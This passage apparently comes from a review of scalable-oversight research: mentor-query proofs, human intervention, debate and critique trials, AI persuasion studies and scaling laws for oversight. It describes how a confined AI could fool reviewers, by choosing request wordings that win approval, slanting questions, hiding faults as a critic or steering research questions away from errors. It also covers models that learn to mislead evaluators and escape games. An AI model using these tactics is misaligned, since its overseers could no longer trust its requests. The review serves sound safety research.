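In all four models, the system in effect asks the mentor "What would you do here?", and the mentor replies with an action. The system chooses only whether to ask, which is one bit per step, so it cannot flatter the mentor, leave out an awkward fact or suggest an answer. The mentor sees the situation directly rather than through the system's description, so the models omit the problem of partial observability.

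The reply also differs, because the file-keeping system's reviewer judges a plan the system has already made, whereas a mentor shows what she would have done. The same person might approve deleting the logs after a quick glance, though it would never have occurred to her to delete them herself. Cohen and Hutter make a similar point about mentors who watch an agent and step in when they see danger. People may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one too complicated for them to stumble into themselves. A proof that relies on what a mentor would do therefore doesn't apply to what a reviewer would approve.

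The proofs by Plaut and colleagues and by Kosoy also treat the mentor's behaviour as a fixed response to the situation. If the reply depends on the wording, the system can learn which wordings get a "yes". Suppose a reviewer would refuse an unsafe request in 95% of wordings, and her errors in different wordings are independent. If the system can choose from twenty wordings, there is a 64% chance that she would approve at least one. If it can also predict her replies, it needs to ask only once, and she would approve 64% of unsafe requests instead of the 5% she would approve if the wordings were chosen at random.

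Cohen and Hutter's model allows the mentor's behaviour to depend on everything that has happened, which would include earlier conversations. However, their safety theorem does not count events that the mentor causes, so a system could talk her into wiping the backup without contradicting the theorem. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably see no benefit in an unprecedented event, which removes one motive for persuading her. But after the first slightly misleading request for permission, further requests of that kind would have a precedent, so this result would no longer apply to them.

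Designers could treat any state in which the mentor's judgement is compromised as a trap. A cautious agent would then avoid manipulating her just as it avoids other traps. This would work best if manipulation were all or nothing, as drugging is. But a mildly slanted question leaves her mostly competent, so it is hard to say where the trap begins.

In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a thread of informal notes, Kosoy also sketches an approach called dialogic reinforcement learning, which allows a much wider range of questions. The system asks its user questions in a formal language, with annotations to explain them. Someone has to translate between the formal terms and the user's own ideas. If the user learns the formal language, she can judge each question for herself, but few people would want to learn it. If the AI translates, it again controls the words that she reads.

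Users also change their minds, sometimes in ways that a model of rational learning can't explain. Kosoy proposes treating the user at each moment as a separate player in a game, with her own beliefs and preferences. This avoids assuming that the mentor has one fixed policy, but it leaves open which player's answer should count when the user gives conflicting answers at different times.

In one variant, the system gives a small probability to a world, W, in which all its assumptions are wrong and it ought to shut down at once. Its designers have it assume that the user understands the question "W?" perfectly, so nobody has to explain it. The system shuts down whenever it thinks it likely enough that she would answer "yes" at some future time when nothing has corrupted her judgement. It therefore cannot choose a favourable wording for its most important question, although it still has to predict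 the answer and decide which futures count as corrupt. Like the rest of dialogic reinforcement learning, this variant is an untested proposal.

### People who block dangerous moves

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested a simpler arrangement in which the system did not have to ask. A person watched a learning agent play Atari video games for four hours and blocked moves that would have led to a catastrophe. A second program learned to imitate the person's decisions and then took over the blocking.

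When the catastrophes were simple to recognise, this prevented all of them without harming the agent's learning. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, used for comparison, failed because of catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned before as it trains on new data. An agent that has stopped making a mistake no longer sees examples of it, so further training may erase what it learned about avoiding that mistake.

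Saunders and colleagues extrapolated from their results to more challenging environments and concluded that the amount of human labour would make the scheme infeasible. The rarer dangerous moves are, the longer a person has to watch to collect enough examples. Suppose the imitating program needs 1,000 examples. If a dangerous move occurs every ten minutes, collecting them takes about 167 hours. If one occurs every ten hours, it takes 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

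Even a well-trained imitator would have to be extremely accurate. If the agent attempted 50,000 dangerous moves during its training and the imitator missed 1 in 1,000, it would still allow 50 catastrophes. If a dangerous move earns points, the agent will also learn to repeat whichever versions the imitator fails to block. The four-hour trial is encouraging evidence that people can pass on a simple rule, such as a ban on an easily visible move, but poor evidence about dangers that people find hard to describe or recognise.

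### Robots that decide when to ask

Researchers later tried to reduce the time people spend watching robots. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained agents to detect and avoid irreversible states and to ask for help if they entered one. In simulated control tasks, their agents learned from less experience and needed fewer interventions than agents trained by existing methods.

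"Irreversible" has a milder meaning here than in the proofs. For example, a robot arm that has pushed an object off a table cannot pick it up, but a person can put it back in a few seconds, so the robot can wait to ask until after the mistake. For a confined AI that has leaked a password, asking afterwards would be too late. The method also lets the robot learn about a danger by running into it several times, which Plaut and colleagues and Kosoy wanted to avoid.

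*UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews several other ways to divide the work between person and machine. In DAgger, an expert specifies what to do in the situations that the learner itself gets into. In HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to take over, while ThriftyDAgger bases that decision on how novel and risky the situation is. RLIF penalizes the robot when a person steps in, so the robot can learn from the interruption even if the correction is clumsy.

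According to *UniIntervene++*, such systems generally still leave the operator to monitor the robot, choose when to intervene and supply the correction. Its own design uses a second learning system, called an intervention agent, to choose when to intervene, supply the correction and determine when the robot may resume control. A person can still take over if necessary. This makes sense if human attention is scarce, but the person then depends on the agent to detect trouble and may have no warning if it misses something.

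### When a language model should ask for clarification

When an instruction leaves out a detail, a language-model agent has to decide whether to ask or guess. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete the old logs without saying how old. If the agent would guess wrong 20% of the time and a wrong guess wastes an hour, guessing wastes twelve minutes on average, so it is better to ask a question that the user can answer in one minute. Commercial coding agents also ask for permission before running some commands.

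An assistant that underestimates its chance of error may guess when it should ask. If it estimates a 1% chance of being wrong, it expects to lose only 36 seconds by guessing, so it goes ahead. A model that can ask for help therefore still needs a reasonable estimate of its chance of error, much as Plaut and colleagues' algorithm needs an accurate measure of similarity.

Rewarding a model only for the final result may not teach it to ask well. If it asks a good question but uses the reply badly, the task fails and training discourages the question along with the mistake. The model may then ask less, get less information and have fewer chances to learn how to use it. Rewarding every question would be no better, because the model would learn to ask users unnecessary questions. It is more promising to reward a question when the reply changes what the model does and improves the result.

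This reasoning assumes that the model asks questions to help it do what the user wants. A system that prefers to have the logs gone might ask only when it expects a "yes", and its low number of questions could then look like commendable independence.

### Questions about behaviour that never happened

A system can also ask people about behaviour before carrying it out. *ReQueST*, the algorithm in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), uses a model of the environment to invent examples of behaviour and asks a user to rate them. It uses the ratings to train a reward model, a program that predicts how much the user would value other behaviour. For example, a user could give a low rating to an imagined car that leaves the road, and the system would learn to avoid this without crashing a real car.

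The trials were simulations in three settings: images of handwritten digits, two-dimensional navigation, and a car-racing game in which the system received only images. In each, ReQueST produced accurate reward models that also worked well in new environments, and it needed fewer questions than methods adapted from earlier work. Before anyone deployed the agent, it also detected reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way that people did not intend.

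ReQueST chooses its questions using four measures of how useful an example would be. The most helpful measure depended on the setting and on how much data the system already had. There was also a trade-off between realistic and informative examples, and the best balance differed between settings. The system learns little from ordinary examples, but people's ratings of examples that are too strange may have little to do with anything it will meet.

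This comes closer than anything in the four proofs to a system that writes its own questions, because the system invents what the user sees. But the question always takes the same form, and the algorithm chooses examples for what they would reveal about the user's aims, not for whether they would win her approval. A reviewer might reasonably ask a confined AI to present its plans similarly, as predicted outcomes for her to rate, though she would then have to trust its predictions.

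Like the Atari trial, this is an early result from systems far weaker than current ones. ReQueST also assumes users can rate the behaviour they see. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* notes this limitation and suggests combining it with recursive reward modelling or iterated amplification, two proposals for using AI systems to help people evaluate behaviour that is too complex for them to judge alone.

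## Experiments with people judging work beyond their ability

Several groups of researchers have tested how well people judge a system's work by giving them questions they could not reliably answer alone, along with a language model that might be wrong. The researchers needed to know the right answers to count the mistakes, so they had to make the task artificially hard by hiding a text, setting a short time limit or choosing a subject the participants had never studied.

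*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) calls this design "sandwiching", a term from an earlier proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The model is better at the task than the participants but worse than experts, who only mark the results at the end. The participants are roughly in the position of people supervising a system more capable than they are, except that the experts can tell them afterwards where they went wrong.

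### Questioning the system

Bowman and colleagues hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, and assigned five to each of two tasks. The first was to answer multiple-choice exam questions, many of which needed specialist knowledge. The second was to answer a question about a 5,000-word story within five minutes, though the story would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants could ask a chat model anything, and could restart the conversation to keep the model from sticking to its earlier answers. They answered 100 questions with the model and then 100 different ones without it.

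| Average accuracy | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| Person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone, an encouraging result for such a simple method. Participants had an advantage, however, because they learned the right answer after each question and could see which of their tactics worked. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one person from each group of five who had scored far above the others without help (84% and 89%). They did so because the design requires people who are worse at the task than the model, but the averages are therefore based on four people per task.

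The participants were also too confident. On 84 of the exam questions, their combined vote had a confidence of 99%, the highest the scale allowed, but only 81% of those answers were right. A reviewer who rechecked only uncertain answers would have missed the 16 that were wrong.

Participants thought that cross-examining the model had helped. They asked it for individual facts before asking for an answer, or asked it separately whether each option was true or false. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that, on the exam questions, people were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so this does not show that longer conversations caused mistakes. But it fits a simpler strategy, in which people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise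 accepted the model's.

A rough calculation shows that the simpler strategy could account for the whole gain. Someone who knows the answers to 43% of four-choice questions and guesses the rest will score about 57%, as the participants did alone. If she accepts the model's answers instead of guessing, and the model is right on 57% of those questions too, she will score 43% + 57% × 0.57, or about 75%, as the participants did with the model. This strategy requires no skill at detecting errors, and it stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question that the person can.

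Recchia and colleagues then ran a trial in which prior knowledge would help little. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants answered, chatted with a model and answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question. They knew the model was usually, but not always, right. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the experimenters asked it directly.

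Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after it. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by accepting its direct answer every time.

For a reviewer, missed errors matter more than overall accuracy. Each participant had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, which gave 192 chances to catch an error. Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of them, a miss rate of about 62%. They also wrongly rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 75% overall while missing every error, so a high overall score is weak evidence of how well a person can review.

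Even the 72 successes overstate what the participants could do. In 20 of them, the model changed its answer during the chat and argued for the correct one. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a system that deceived competently or was consistently mistaken.

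### Training on approval, and too little time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human approval makes its errors harder to catch. They trained on questions about long stories and on programming problems, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that Lang and colleagues modelled. Evaluators then had three to ten minutes to decide whether an output was correct.

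After the training, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at either task. The miss rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, rose by 24.1 percentage points for the stories and 18.3 for the programs. The comparison was with the same kind of model before the training, so the rate rose because the outputs had become harder to judge, not because the evaluators had become worse at their job.

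Nobody had trained the models to mislead anyone. The result is what one would expect from Lang and colleagues' theory. It also supports Armstrong's worry about rewarding an oracle for answers that people approve of, though the effect appeared in ordinary answers, not in attempts to escape.

With a few hours per program, the evaluators might have caught many more errors. But reviewers in real institutions also have time limits, and the institutions need a rule for work left unfinished. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a simulation of legal review in which one group of participants had an AI assistant and the other did not. Participants had ten minutes per case to mark each requirement on a list as satisfied or not satisfied. The software marked any they left blank as satisfied, so a slow reviewer could approve requirements without checking them. Marking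 blanks as not satisfied would be safer for questions from a confined AI, although it would block more harmless questions.

### How critique is meant to help

When another model points out a fault, a reviewer only has to check one place instead of searching the whole output. Suppose the file-keeping system submits a forty-page plan for moving a company's archive. A critic, which is a second model or another copy of the first, flags a step on page 31 that deletes a folder before copying it. The reviewer reads page 31, confirms the fault and rejects the plan. She can do this without being able to write the plan herself or understanding the other 39 pages.

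The reply on Arbital called for this kind of help. It works if the critic finds the fault, reports it, and describes it in terms the reviewer can check.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports an early trial in which people looked for flaws in written answers, either alone or with a list of criticisms from a model. With the list, they found more flaws of every type and severity in about the same time, and they gave the answers lower ratings. Most of the criticisms they submitted used one from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of those further.

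That last figure could mean that the model's criticisms were good, or that people copied them without much thought. Most of the increase came from minor flaws, although people also found more major and critical ones. A longer list of flaws does not necessarily lead to better decisions, because a reviewer who receives eleven trivial complaints and one serious one may miss the serious one, or reject a safe plan because it looks bad. The trial counted flaws and recorded ratings, but it did not measure how often people approved something they should have rejected.

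The critic had also learned from the work of the same pool of people it was helping. The paper describes this as using models to make people more careful. That helps reviewers, but it is different from showing them a type of flaw they would never have recognised.

Critique fails most obviously when the critic does not report a real fault. A critic that is a copy of the system under review may share that system's blind spots or, in the worst case, its aims. The reviewer cannot tell from an empty list of faults whether the plan is sound or the critic is hiding something. A critic can also invent faults, and a reviewer who cannot follow the details cannot distinguish these from real ones.

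Experimenters have also varied how much of the model's work to show. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes ten experiments in which people judged whether statements were accurate, with a separate group of about 72 people in each. The groups were shown different selections from the model's search results, evidence, reasoning, judgement and confidence, and one group saw a complete case for each answer, "accurate" and "inaccurate". All the groups rated only the 611 examples on which the model's confidence was 75% or lower. Reviewing only low-confidence examples is a sensible use of people's time if the model is honest and well calibrated, but it would be dangerous with a confined AI, because the system could avoid review by reporting high confidence.

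### How debate is meant to help

Debate gives the critic an opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, and in its simplest form it has four steps:

1. Two equally capable systems receive opposite answers to a question.
2. Each argues for its answer and attacks the other's argument.
3. They respond to each other for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A person reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the winner gets the reward.

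Suppose one system claims that the backup holds a copy of every log, and the other is rewarded for showing that it does not. There may be 5,000 logs, too many for the reviewer to check. The second system has an incentive to name a missing log, and the reviewer then has to look for only that file. If the file is there, the first system has an incentive to say so. Neither system has to be honest by nature. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose when the opponent is equally capable.

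For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues recruited 30 people, trained them as judges and kept the 21 who performed best in a test phase. The judges had to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they could not see. Two copies of a language model, which could see the story, debated for three rounds. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text.

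Judges who read a debate were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for judges who saw only the question and the two answers. In a third arrangement, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer while the judge questioned it, and judges were right 78% of the time. People who could read the stories had scored 89% on similar questions in earlier work, and Khan and colleagues expect careful readers to do at least that well on the questions in their own study. Judges also estimated their chances of being right more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy.

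In another version, judges could comment or ask questions between rounds. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, this made little difference to human judges' accuracy. Most of the benefit seems to have come from having an opponent in the exchange.

The 88% is the best result for human judges in this group of experiments, but the judges were unusual in lacking information rather than skill, like the astronomers looking for Neptune. They could understand the story but did not have its text, which the debaters could supply in verified pieces. Debate does not always help even in such cases, since two experiments from 2022 found that short debates did not help people with questions about similar stories.

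Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran debates without a hidden text or verified quotations. They asked people about ten scientific and technical developments that few non-specialists know well, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debates had three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic.

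After a debate, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 answers correct) to 57.6% (53 of 92). After consultancy, in which a single adviser helped the judge, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps people correct their beliefs and consultancy does not. The rise after a debate was statistically significant, but it began below the 50% expected from guessing. With so few judges, the final score has a margin of error of about ten points, so it is not clearly better than chance. Some of the rise may also have come from people who guessed badly the first time and then guessed again.

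Other results from the same trial are more useful to anyone setting up a review team. When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' answers by a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the matter after the debate added nothing (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it). Judges who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, against 61% for all judges. This suggests that a team should collect independent verdicts before anyone talks, and treat high confidence as a modest point in an answer's favour. (Language models in the judge's place benefited from debate much less consistently.)

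### What to compare debate with

Khan et al. and Carro et al. both assigned the single adviser its answer, and half the time that answer was wrong, so a judge who always believed the adviser would score 50%. In ordinary use, a model argues for its own answer, which may be correct far more than half the time. In that case, a judge would find it hard to do better than always trusting the model.

Recchia and colleagues used this stricter comparison. In the trial with 192 people, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers, in effect a one-round debate, before they chatted with it. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the questions where the model's direct answer was wrong, those who had read both arguments did better. That analysis was not planned in advance, so it needs repeating, but it concerns the cases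 that matter most to a reviewer. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using any such method had done better overall than people who simply heard a modern model's own answer. The 2026 trial by Carro and colleagues is not such an experiment, because its adviser argued for assigned answers rather than giving its own.

Debate can fail in several ways even if both systems try to win. The dispute may come down to a step that the judge cannot check, so she has to choose the side that sounds better. A false argument may be so long and tangled that the opponent can detect that it is wrong but cannot locate the error. Sometimes there is no evidence to point to, as in jessicat's example of a picture that contains no hidden message. Two copies of one model may also share an error, so neither points it out.

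Debate would help more with a request for permission when the reviewer can check the disputed claim. She can look in a backup to see whether it contains particular logs, but neither side can show her whether the system will misuse the free disk space next month.

### Measured persuasion

The judges in these trials were trying to find the truth, and the models had at most a few hundred words in which to mislead them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measures how far AI systems can change people's minds when that is their whole task. The paper, first released in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four preregistered experiments.

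In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British public policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders could win cash prizes, and the debaters among them chose the issues and were paid to research them. The table gives the average shift in agreement, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated.

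| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

None of the human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages as short as the debaters' and at the same speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with the unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21p, and talking to a professional fundraiser by about 7p.

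When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the conversation.

These experiments are far better evidence than Yudkowsky's five games. They show that a current system can change people's opinions through text more than skilled people can, and that the people being persuaded are poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. A reviewer who relies on a feeling that something is off could therefore miss false claims.

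The experiments' implications for trained reviewers are less clear, because all of the experts in them were persuaders. The people they tried to persuade were members of the public who had agreed to a chat. They had not been told to be suspicious, had no records or colleagues to consult, and had nothing to lose by changing their minds. Opinions about policy also can't be checked against a correct answer, so someone who moves 13 points towards a position may have been misled or may have learned something. A reviewer's decision can be a clear mistake, such as approving the deletion of the only copy of the logs.

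Knowledge of the issue gave people some protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among those who knew relatively little and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The difference is small, and the experiments cannot show whether people who check claims professionally would resist much better.

The conversations also lasted a median of 14 minutes, far longer than a reviewer needs to give a confined AI. She can read one short question, close the window and decide later. The result for short, slow messages supports this kind of limit, although it only brought the AI down to the level of an elite debater. The fading of the effects is less reassuring, because it took months and an approval takes effect at once.

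### A trial of AI-written questions

In nearly all of these experiments, the systems answered questions or argued for a position, and they seldom wrote questions themselves. The main exception is a second trial by Recchia and colleagues, in which a model wrote questions for people to investigate.

Researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. Participants read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were right most of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

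One item asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 chose the first version, and its stated reason was that the second used the word for "scream". Its list of questions gave high priority to looking up the words for "cry" and "scream" and medium priority to checking the grammar of the rest of the sentence. If the real fault lay in the grammar, a participant who began with the high-priority questions would find that GPT-4 had described both words correctly, and would trust its wrong answer more than before.

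The lists did not help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, while accepting GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75%. The lists made people more doubtful of GPT-4's correct answers but not of its wrong ones. Among the first 67 participants, those with the lists did significantly worse. The difference disappeared among the remaining 39, who earned a $15 bonus for most correct answers, but that group is too small to show whether the bonus was the reason.

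Subject experts thought only about 40% of the AI-written questions were likely to lead a non-expert's research somewhere useful. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, its list contained at least one question the experts considered helpful, but participants had to pick it out from about six, which takes some of the knowledge they lacked.

In both groups, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. This bias is closely related to people's readiness to trust a machine's output. A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the result gives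 a reviewer some reason to form her own view before reading the system's.

As far as anyone knows, GPT-4 was not trying to protect its wrong answers. A system that was could write a list of sensible questions, none of which led to the error, and the participants' results suggest that few of them would have noticed. They also had an easier task than a reviewer of a confined AI, because every question on the list was safe to investigate and they were not asked to decide whether a question should be answered at all.

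## Experiments that vary the capability gap

Each trial with human judges measured only one gap, between a group of recruits and the model they worked with. Such trials cannot show how quickly judgement fails as the gap widens, because researchers cannot make the same people slightly less capable and repeat the trial. Researchers therefore often use a weaker language model as the judge. They can give judges of many different strengths the same questions and repeat the test cheaply whenever they change a setting. Benchmark scores give a rough measure of the gap.

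### Weak judges and strong debaters

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial that varied the capability gap, with nine tasks and 128 questions per task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were Gemma 7B (the weakest), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. In some tasks, only the debaters could read an article that contained the answer. In others, the judge had the same information as the debaters, so any gap between them was in skill.

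Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy where the adviser had an assigned answer. The benefit over a judge answering alone was less consistent. When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except the weakest, though all of them did better still if they could read the article. When nothing was hidden and the questions were text only, debate made Gemma 7B less accurate, helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. It also made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself. So the benefit of debate does not simply rise or fall with the capability gap. Kenton and colleagues suspect that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the debates.

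They also examined cases in which the adviser argued for the answer it would have given anyway, which was correct for 84% of these text questions. Judges found the adviser equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In the equivalent debates, judges caught far more of the wrong answers but rejected somewhat more of the right ones. A reviewer who worries more about accepting wrong answers than rejecting right ones would therefore prefer debate.

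### What a symmetric contest would predict

Chess players have a standard way of turning a gap in ability into a chance of winning. In the Elo system each player has a rating, and the weaker player's expected chance is

P = 1/(1 + 10^(gap/400))

where the gap is the difference between the two ratings.

| Gap in rating points | Weaker player's chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |

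Every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so at 800 points the weaker player's chance is about 1%.

The Elo formula used in chess describes a symmetric contest, in which both players do the same job under the same rules. Applied to review, it would predict that a reviewer rated 400 points below the system succeeds about once in eleven attempts. But review is asymmetric, because the system produces a plan and the reviewer checks it. Checking may be much easier, just as testing a key in a lock is faster than cutting the key. It can also be harder, since a system hiding one fault in a forty-page plan can choose the page, and the reviewer has to look at all of them. To predict how review will go, researchers need to rate the two jobs separately.

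### Scaling laws for oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this for 14 language models. They used four games, each between a "Guard", who tries to maintain oversight, and a "Houdini", who tries to defeat it:

- Mafia, a party game in which villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among them.
- Debate, in which the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis.
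- Backdoor Code, in which the Guard inspects a program for a hidden fault.
- Wargames, a role-played story in which a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping.

In each game, Engels and colleagues matched the models against one another and recorded how often each Guard beat each Houdini. They then gave every model two ratings per game, one as Guard (E_G) and one as Houdini (E_H), and chose the values that best fitted the results under the formula

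P(Guard wins) = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

This is the Elo formula again, but a weaker model can now be the favourite if the Guard's job is easier.

To relate these ratings to general ability, they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which chatbot's answers people prefer. They expected a curve with three parts. Below some level of ability g₁, a model cannot play the game at all, so its rating is flat. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, the rating rises in a straight line with slope α. Above g₂, the model already plays as well as the game allows and the rating is flat again:

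E(g) = E₁ if g ≤ g₁
E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g₁ < g < g₂
E(g) = E₂ if g ≥ g₂

They tested this shape on a simple counting game. Two players take turns to raise a count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who lands on 1, 6, 11 and 16 cannot lose, so a player who knows this gains nothing from further intelligence. The models' ratings showed all three parts of the curve. For the oversight games, they used a statistical test that penalises unnecessary complexity to decide whether the data justified including the flat parts.

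| Game | Guard's rating as ability rises | Houdini's rating as ability rises | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises steeply | Rises less steeply | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Roughly flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Roughly flat | 9.4% |

The pattern for Backdoor Code, which looks the most worrying, arose because stronger models more often produced a fault that worked at all. Their working faults were no harder to find than those written by weaker models. The debate figure is less reassuring than it looks because a judge who guessed at random would score 50%, whereas players who moved at random in the other games would almost never win.

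The percentages in the last column are calculated success rates for "nested" oversight, not results of single games. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance.

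Extra steps in a chain of overseers can help if the Guard's job is easier than the Houdini's, but they can't create that advantage. Suppose the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and both Guard and Houdini ratings rise point for point with ability. If Guards and Houdinis of equal ability have equal chances, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 24% of the time and both succeed less than 6% of the time, so adding an intermediate model makes oversight less likely to succeed. If Guards instead have a 400-point advantage over Houdinis of equal ability, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed about 58% of the time. A third step would lower the overall chance again.

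The success rates at 400 points are rough projections. The strongest and weakest of the 14 models were only 274 points apart, so no pair had a 400-point gap. The projections also assume that the fitted lines continue without flattening. Each debate dataset had only 20 questions, and the models acted as deceivers because they were prompted to. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden faults were often obvious to people and that acting out an escape in a story is very different from escaping.

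### Proofs that a weak judge can check

Some computer science results are much more favourable to the weaker party. Suppose someone claims that 8,633 is not prime. Finding its factors takes a little work, but anyone given 89 and 97 can multiply them and confirm the claim. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find the factors in general, but multiplying them is still quick. The reviewer here doesn't need to be nearly as capable as the system, and an Elo formula based on their general abilities would be badly wrong.

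*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies this idea to a person reviewing one model's answer. She accepts the answer only if it passes certain checks, each with a known maximum chance of passing a false claim. If that maximum is one in four and the checks are independent, a false claim has less than a 0.1% chance of passing five, however eloquent the model is. Someone still has to devise such checks, which is easier for arithmetic than for a request to delete files.

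Debate can extend such checking to much longer arguments. Suppose a system reports the result of a million-step calculation, and its opponent says the result is wrong. The system gives the intermediate result at the halfway point, and the opponent says which half contains the error. They repeat this with that half, and after 20 divisions they are arguing about one step, which the judge can check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved in 2018 that a judge with limited computing power could use a structured debate to settle problems far too complex for the judge alone. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) concludes that the judge has to inspect very few bits of a debate's transcript, even for complex tasks.

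These proofs require a debater who can always find the faulty half. The 2018 theorem guaranteed this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real system has. A dishonest debater can exploit this limit by dividing an easy question into parts that neither side can answer.

In one example, a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into four ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of these four claims is false, but the honest debater cannot tell which, so he will probably challenge the wrong one and lose. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and such arguments have arisen in experiments without anyone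 planning them.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a way for the honest side to win without finding the flaw. It has four steps:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into a few smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
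3. Alice chooses one of them and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They divide that claim in turn, and continue until a person can judge what remains. Alice gains if Bob's probabilities prove wrong in the direction she named, and loses if they are wrong in the other direction.

In the example of the large number, Bob knows that exactly one range contains the smaller factor, but not which. He gives each of the four claims a 75% chance of being true, and no chance that all four are true. Alice cannot beat these estimates unless she can guess the factor's range better than chance. Bob has therefore rejected her argument without locating the factor, which neither of them can do.

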